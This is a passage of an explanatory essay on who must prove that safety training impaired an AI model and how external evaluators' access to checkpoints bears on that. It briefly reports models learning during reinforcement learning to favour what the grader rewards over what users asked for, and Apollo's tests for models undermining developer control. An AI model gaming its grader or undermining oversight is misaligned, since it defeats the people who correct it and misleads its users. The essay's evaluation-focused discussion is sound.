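Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to delay an upgrade to a model that checks prescriptions. If using an impaired model would do four times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, the hospital should wait when the probability of impairment exceeds 20%, so the 30% from the example above is enough. A journalist who thinks a false accusation would do three times as much harm as a missed story needs a probability of 75%, so 30% is much too low. A developer considering whether to weaken its safety training should probably require an even higher probability, because a mistake could harm people who never used the model.

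Running another test takes comparatively little effort, so fairly weak evidence can justify it. Altman and Bland argue that looking for evidence matters more when the suspected harm is more serious or more people are exposed to it. A large test can therefore be justified for a small loss in a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, even if nobody has yet shown that the loss exists.

The burden also differs between the parts of the accusation:

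| Claim | What the accuser should show first | What the developer should then provide |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs changed | Replies to the same prompts that differ by more than ordinary variation | A record of changes to the weights, prompts and filters |
| The model lost capability | A significant paired drop that recurs on new questions, with refusals counted separately | Results for both checkpoints after equal elicitation, or a non-inferiority test |
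| The model became less honest | More contradictions that serve a purpose, or more misreported documents, than in the older version | Separate counts of honest answers, lies and evasions, from a test that catches a copy trained to deceive |
| Safety training was the cause | A reason to suspect it, such as losses concentrated around sensitive subjects | A comparison with a copy trained without the safety data |

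Capability and honesty need different treatment because a developer can put an upper bound on how much ability at algebra a model has lost, but has no comparable way to bound dishonesty in general. It is more reasonable to ask developers for results on particular kinds of honesty. Faithfulness to a document is the easiest to start with, since anyone can compare a summary with its source.

Anyone who claims that safety fine-tuning caused no material loss also has a burden of proof. This includes companies that advertise safety without any loss of ability and researchers who say they have removed the safety tax. They should support the claim with a margin and an interval, even if nobody has alleged a loss.

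### What developers disclose

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model's exam scores and calibration before and after post-training, which shows that a company can publish such figures without releasing the weights. If OpenAI had also published the marks for each question, outsiders could have calculated confidence intervals for the differences.

After the problems with Claude Code, Anthropic accepted part of the burden of proof for changes to the tool's system prompt. It promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every such change. For any change that might reduce intelligence, it also promised longer trials, a wider set of tests and a gradual release. Safety training seems to be a change of that kind, although Anthropic made the promise while discussing Claude Code.

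The same episode shows why a developer's own clean results shouldn't be taken as proof that nothing was lost. The harmful line in the system prompt had passed Anthropic's first tests, and a developer can honestly report no loss because its tests missed it.

Outside evaluators have already had some access to earlier versions of models. In a Future of Life Institute survey (2025), OpenAI reported that it had given assessors early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final release candidates. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 over eight days in April 2026.

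"Early" here means before release, and a checkpoint from two weeks before release may already have gone through all of its safety training. To make a claim about safety training, an evaluator needs to know which training took place between the two versions.

### Whether embedded evaluators will see earlier checkpoints

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Anthropic said the evaluators would observe training and talk to staff, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

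By mid-October, six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to Anthropic's internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings. Access this broad could well include earlier checkpoints, though CNA doesn't mention them. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as SecureBio, get less information and need approval to publish.

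OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors will receive model checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. The terms differ considerably:

- METR can sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and decide for itself what to investigate within that run. Its subject is misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer intended.
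- Apollo Research gets selected models and training checkpoints for four months. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI must agree to the models, periods and questions.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks with a handful of models and some of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will monitor training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

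Some outsiders can therefore now see earlier checkpoints. They can't necessarily choose the two that would settle a dispute over safety training. None of the four organizations has the task of measuring lost capability, and their work has more to do with honesty. Apollo Research has worked with OpenAI on how models change during post-training. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions a finding that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what the user asked for. An outsider with only the final model could not have found that trend.

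Critics say OpenAI's arrangements fall short of Altman's promise. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but notes that they are short and restrict whom the evaluators can talk to. Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the evaluators investigate. Transluce itself calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's.

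The restrictions on publishing could matter as much as those on access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A checkpoint from before safety training would probably count as one, so Transluce might measure a loss and be unable to report it publicly. It can still give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It will also publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers could at least tell whether evidence is missing because a test found nothing or because nobody could run the test.

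### Safety cases

Some developers already accept a burden of proof when they write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Reviewers look for gaps in the argument, and it fails if the evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI describes the new assessments as complementing its safety cases, and Transluce will be able to read some of the documents behind them.

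Apollo's assignment has a similar structure. According to thezvi, Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for undermining their developer's control, that demanding tests don't provoke such behaviour, that it hasn't occurred during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Each is a claim that something bad is absent, and Apollo's job is to try to disprove it.

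A developer could add a claim about impairment in the same form. For example, it might claim that safety training reduced accuracy by less than 2 percentage points in each of mathematics, programming and medicine. The evidence could be a non-inferiority test, a demonstration that the test detects the loss in a weakened copy of the model, and a separate count of refusals. Reviewers could then challenge the choice of subjects or the 2-point margin. The developer would still have written the argument and chosen the evidence, so someone else should be able to rerun at least some of the tests.

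Safety cases also give developers a reason to welcome low scores. A developer that wants to show a model can't help make a biological weapon needs it to fail virology questions even after serious efforts at elicitation. But the developer also wants to show customers that safety training didn't damage the model's knowledge of biology. It could be tempted to tell a regulator that the model lacks an ability and tell customers that the model has it but declines to use it. Reviewers can prevent this by requiring the same elicitation for both claims. If a few worked examples bring the virology score back up, the developer has good evidence that safety training didn't destroy the knowledge, but it can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks that knowledge.
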